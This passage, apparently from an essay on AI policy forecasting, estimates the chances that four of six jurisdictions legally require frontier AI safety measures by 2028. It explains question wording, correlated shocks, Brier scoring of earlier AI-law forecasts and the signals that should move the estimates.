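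The objections are strong for frontier AI. A rule that works where people trust the authorities may fail where they don't. The American government is more likely to learn from California than from Finland. Rules also spread slowly between countries, as privacy laws did over half a century. And the three Nordic EU members have little to show others, because the Commission, not national authorities, supervises frontier developers. Norway's clash with Meta suggests a more promising route, because a board that could bind all the countries involved extended the Norwegian ban without each having to choose to copy it.

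### Writing a question that has an answer

A usable forecasting question names the states, the layer and the date. "Will AI rules converge?" can't be scored, because two informed people could look at the same laws in 2028 and disagree on the answer. The exact wording also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, which also counted him as out if he was unable to carry out his duties. Read literally, half an hour of incapacity might have been enough.

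Suppose the question is whether four of six jurisdictions (the EU, South Korea, the United States at federal level, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan) will legally require frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2028. The term "frontier safety framework" needs a definition first. California's statute requires such a document, but in the EU only the voluntary code of practice includes one, so a strict judge of the forecast could decide that not even the EU qualifies.

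A better version asks whether, on 31 December 2028, at least four of the six have a law in force that obliges developers or providers of the most capable AI models to take measures against severe risks and to report to a public authority. Some further choices will prevent later arguments:

- A law counts even if fines have not started, so South Korea's grace period doesn't matter.
- A power to make rules doesn't count until a government has used it, which matters for the British clause.
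- State laws and voluntary promises don't count for the United States, so neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord does.
- A duty limited to one severe risk, such as large cyberattacks, counts. Otherwise Japan's answer could depend on a late change in drafting.

By this definition the EU and South Korea already qualify, so two of the other four must follow.

The question covers only whether rules exist. Separate questions could cover their content, such as whether all the laws require a serious incident to be reported within fifteen days, or their application, such as whether each authority has taken at least one formal decision. The date needs equal care. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, so a forecast that they would apply by the end of 2026 was wrong, even if the forecaster had correctly judged the EU's commitment to them.

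### Why a shared shock changes the odds

Assume for simplicity that each of the four undecided states has a 30 percent chance of passing such a law in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four act is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 percent. The chance that none does is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a shock that affects all four governments, such as an AI-driven attack on hospitals in several countries. The shock would raise each state's chance to 75 percent, and without it each has only a 15 percent chance. The average for each state is still 30 percent, because 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 15 = 30. The table shows how this affects the total. Its second column counts how many of the fifteen pairs among the six jurisdictions would be alike, meaning both have a law or both lack one.

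| How many of the four act | Pairs alike, of 15 | Probability if independent | Probability with a possible shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 24% | 39% |
| One | 6 | 41% | 29% |
| Two | 7 | 26% | 13% |
| Three | 10 | 8% | 11% |
| All four | 15 | 1% | 8% |

The shared shock makes both extremes more likely. The chance that all four states act rises to 8 percent, nearly ten times as high as before, and the chance that none acts rises from 24 to 39 percent. A company that plans for rules in one or two more countries would be preparing for an outcome that has become much less likely.

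The middle column also shows a weakness in the question, because four laws out of six would show that the rule has spread but not that the six states have converged. Seven of the fifteen pairs are alike today, and seven would still be alike if two more states legislated. Convergence would require at least three of the four states without a law to act, and the chance of this rises from 8 to 19 percent when the forecast includes the possible shock. The chance that at least two act barely changes, from 35 to 32 percent, so correlation matters much more for forecasting convergence than for forecasting spread.

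A forecaster who wants to express a view on shared causes has to forecast how many states will act. The forecast for each state alone would be 30 percent whether or not the states share causes.

### The four undecided states

The chances differ by country, and Japan is the closest to a law. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to complete its bill early and send it to parliament, though the outline gives no date and no threshold for which models it would cover. The working group noted that some companies had refused to cooperate with an official inquiry under the current law, which gives ministers a reason to strengthen it. A chance of about 75 percent seems reasonable for Japan.

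The forecast for Britain is less certain. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that common international principles should come before an AI bill. He wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, which would leave about a year for legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could offer a faster route, but only if the government uses its new powers to impose duties on developers. A figure of 35 percent allows for both routes.

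The new US Congress wants stricter AI rules, but the president doesn't. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill will have to survive a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. The next president takes office three weeks after the question closes, so Trump could veto a bill at any time in the forecast period. That suggests about a 20 percent chance that stricter rules become law before the question closes.

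Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots. A Canadian safety advocate says the bill's effect depends heavily on details still to be worked out (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Since the bill concerns chatbots and not severe risks from frontier models, 20 percent again seems fair.

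If the four states decide independently, these figures give a 48 percent chance that at least two act and a 12 percent chance that at least three do. A shock with a 25 percent chance of happening might raise the probability of action to 95 percent in Japan, 70 percent in Britain, and 50 percent in the United States and Canada. Allowing for this shock while keeping each state's average probability the same changes the chances to 43 and 17 percent. The rule therefore has slightly less than an even chance of reaching four of the six states by the end of 2028, and perhaps a one-in-six chance of convergence among them. These estimates rest on judgements, and changing Britain's probability alone by 15 points would noticeably change the chance of reaching four.

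### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been betting on AI law for several years, and the resolved questions allow a modest check. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives 0.25. Someone who gives the four-of-six question 43 percent will score (1 − 0.43)², or 0.32, if it happens and 0.43², or 0.18, if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is *q* but announce *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

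| Question | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU publish the adopted AI Act before 25 May 2024? | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Will the AI Act regulate foundation models? | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Will the US enact a law regulating AI before 2026? | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The questions are Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*. The excellent scores are for final forecasts, made when the answer was nearly known, so they hide earlier errors. For the publication question, Good Judgment Open also compares each forecaster with the crowd's median over the life of the question, on a scale where the worst score is 2. The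 best forecaster beat the median by 0.98, which suggests that the typical forecaster expected the EU to meet the deadline for much of the five months the question was open.

The same caution applies to *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021). The community's forecast of 30 May 2024 was only nine days too late, but people could keep revising it for more than two years. A fair test would use the forecasts they made at the start, because anyone asking about 2028 now also needs a forecast made years in advance.

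These questions also covered decisions already in progress, or a Congress that was clearly not about to act. Surprises are more likely where one person can stop a bill. A market on Mantic's *Will California Senate Bill 1047* resolved no after the governor vetoed the bill, although the legislature had passed it. Predictions that combine two events can also be hard to score. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews its own forecast that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The order came in December 2025, but the court has not ruled, so the forecast can't yet be marked right or wrong.

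Prediction markets on US AI law in 2026 differ widely, partly because their rules count different events, so comparing their prices without reading the rules would be a mistake. In early January, traders gave a 37 percent chance to Mantic's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which also counts an executive order. On 3 June, Kalshi traders gave a 17 percent chance to a law regulating AI by the end of the year, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, but only about $7,100 had been traded in total. Polymarket's version, reproduced in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, counts provisions such as a ban on releasing certain models or a limit on how companies train them.

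In May 2026 traders also put a 63 percent chance on formal EU enforcement against the provider of a systemic-risk model by the end of the year. That question, on Mantic, counts a formal request for information as enforcement, so a letter could be enough for a yes. It is about how the law is applied, which the questions about statutes do not cover.

Brier scores need careful interpretation when outcomes share a cause. A forecaster who gives each of the four states a 30 percent chance of acting scores 0.09 on each if none acts and 0.49 on each if all do. Because one shock could lead all four to act, four good scores in a year without a shock would be closer to one successful forecast than to four.

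### Signs that should move the estimate

Some events over the next two years would justify a substantial change:

- Japan's government submits its bill with a threshold for which models it covers. A bill delayed beyond 2027 should lower the estimate sharply, because Japan is the likeliest of the four.
- Britain's parliament passes the clause on AI companies and ministers publish draft duties under it. Passage alone should count for less.
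- G20 members agree on a compact in November 2027 that contains specific duties, such as a deadline for incident reports. A text of general principles should hardly matter, since allied states have signed several of those already.
- The White House supports an American bill that sets duties for developers. A bill that only blocks state laws would point the other way, because it would remove existing rules without replacing them.
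- A serious incident harms people in several of the six jurisdictions. This should raise all four estimates together, and a forecaster who raises only one has forgotten the shared shock.

How much a sign should change the estimate depends on how much more often it appears before a law than without one. Suppose that 90 percent of governments that end up legislating introduce a bill by mid-2027, and that 30 percent of those that don't legislate also do. The second figure can't be very low, since Canada's last AI bill died in parliament. A Canadian frontier bill by that date would triple the odds of a law from 1:4 to 3:4, raising the estimate from 20 percent to 43. Without a bill by then, the estimate would fall to about 3 percent.
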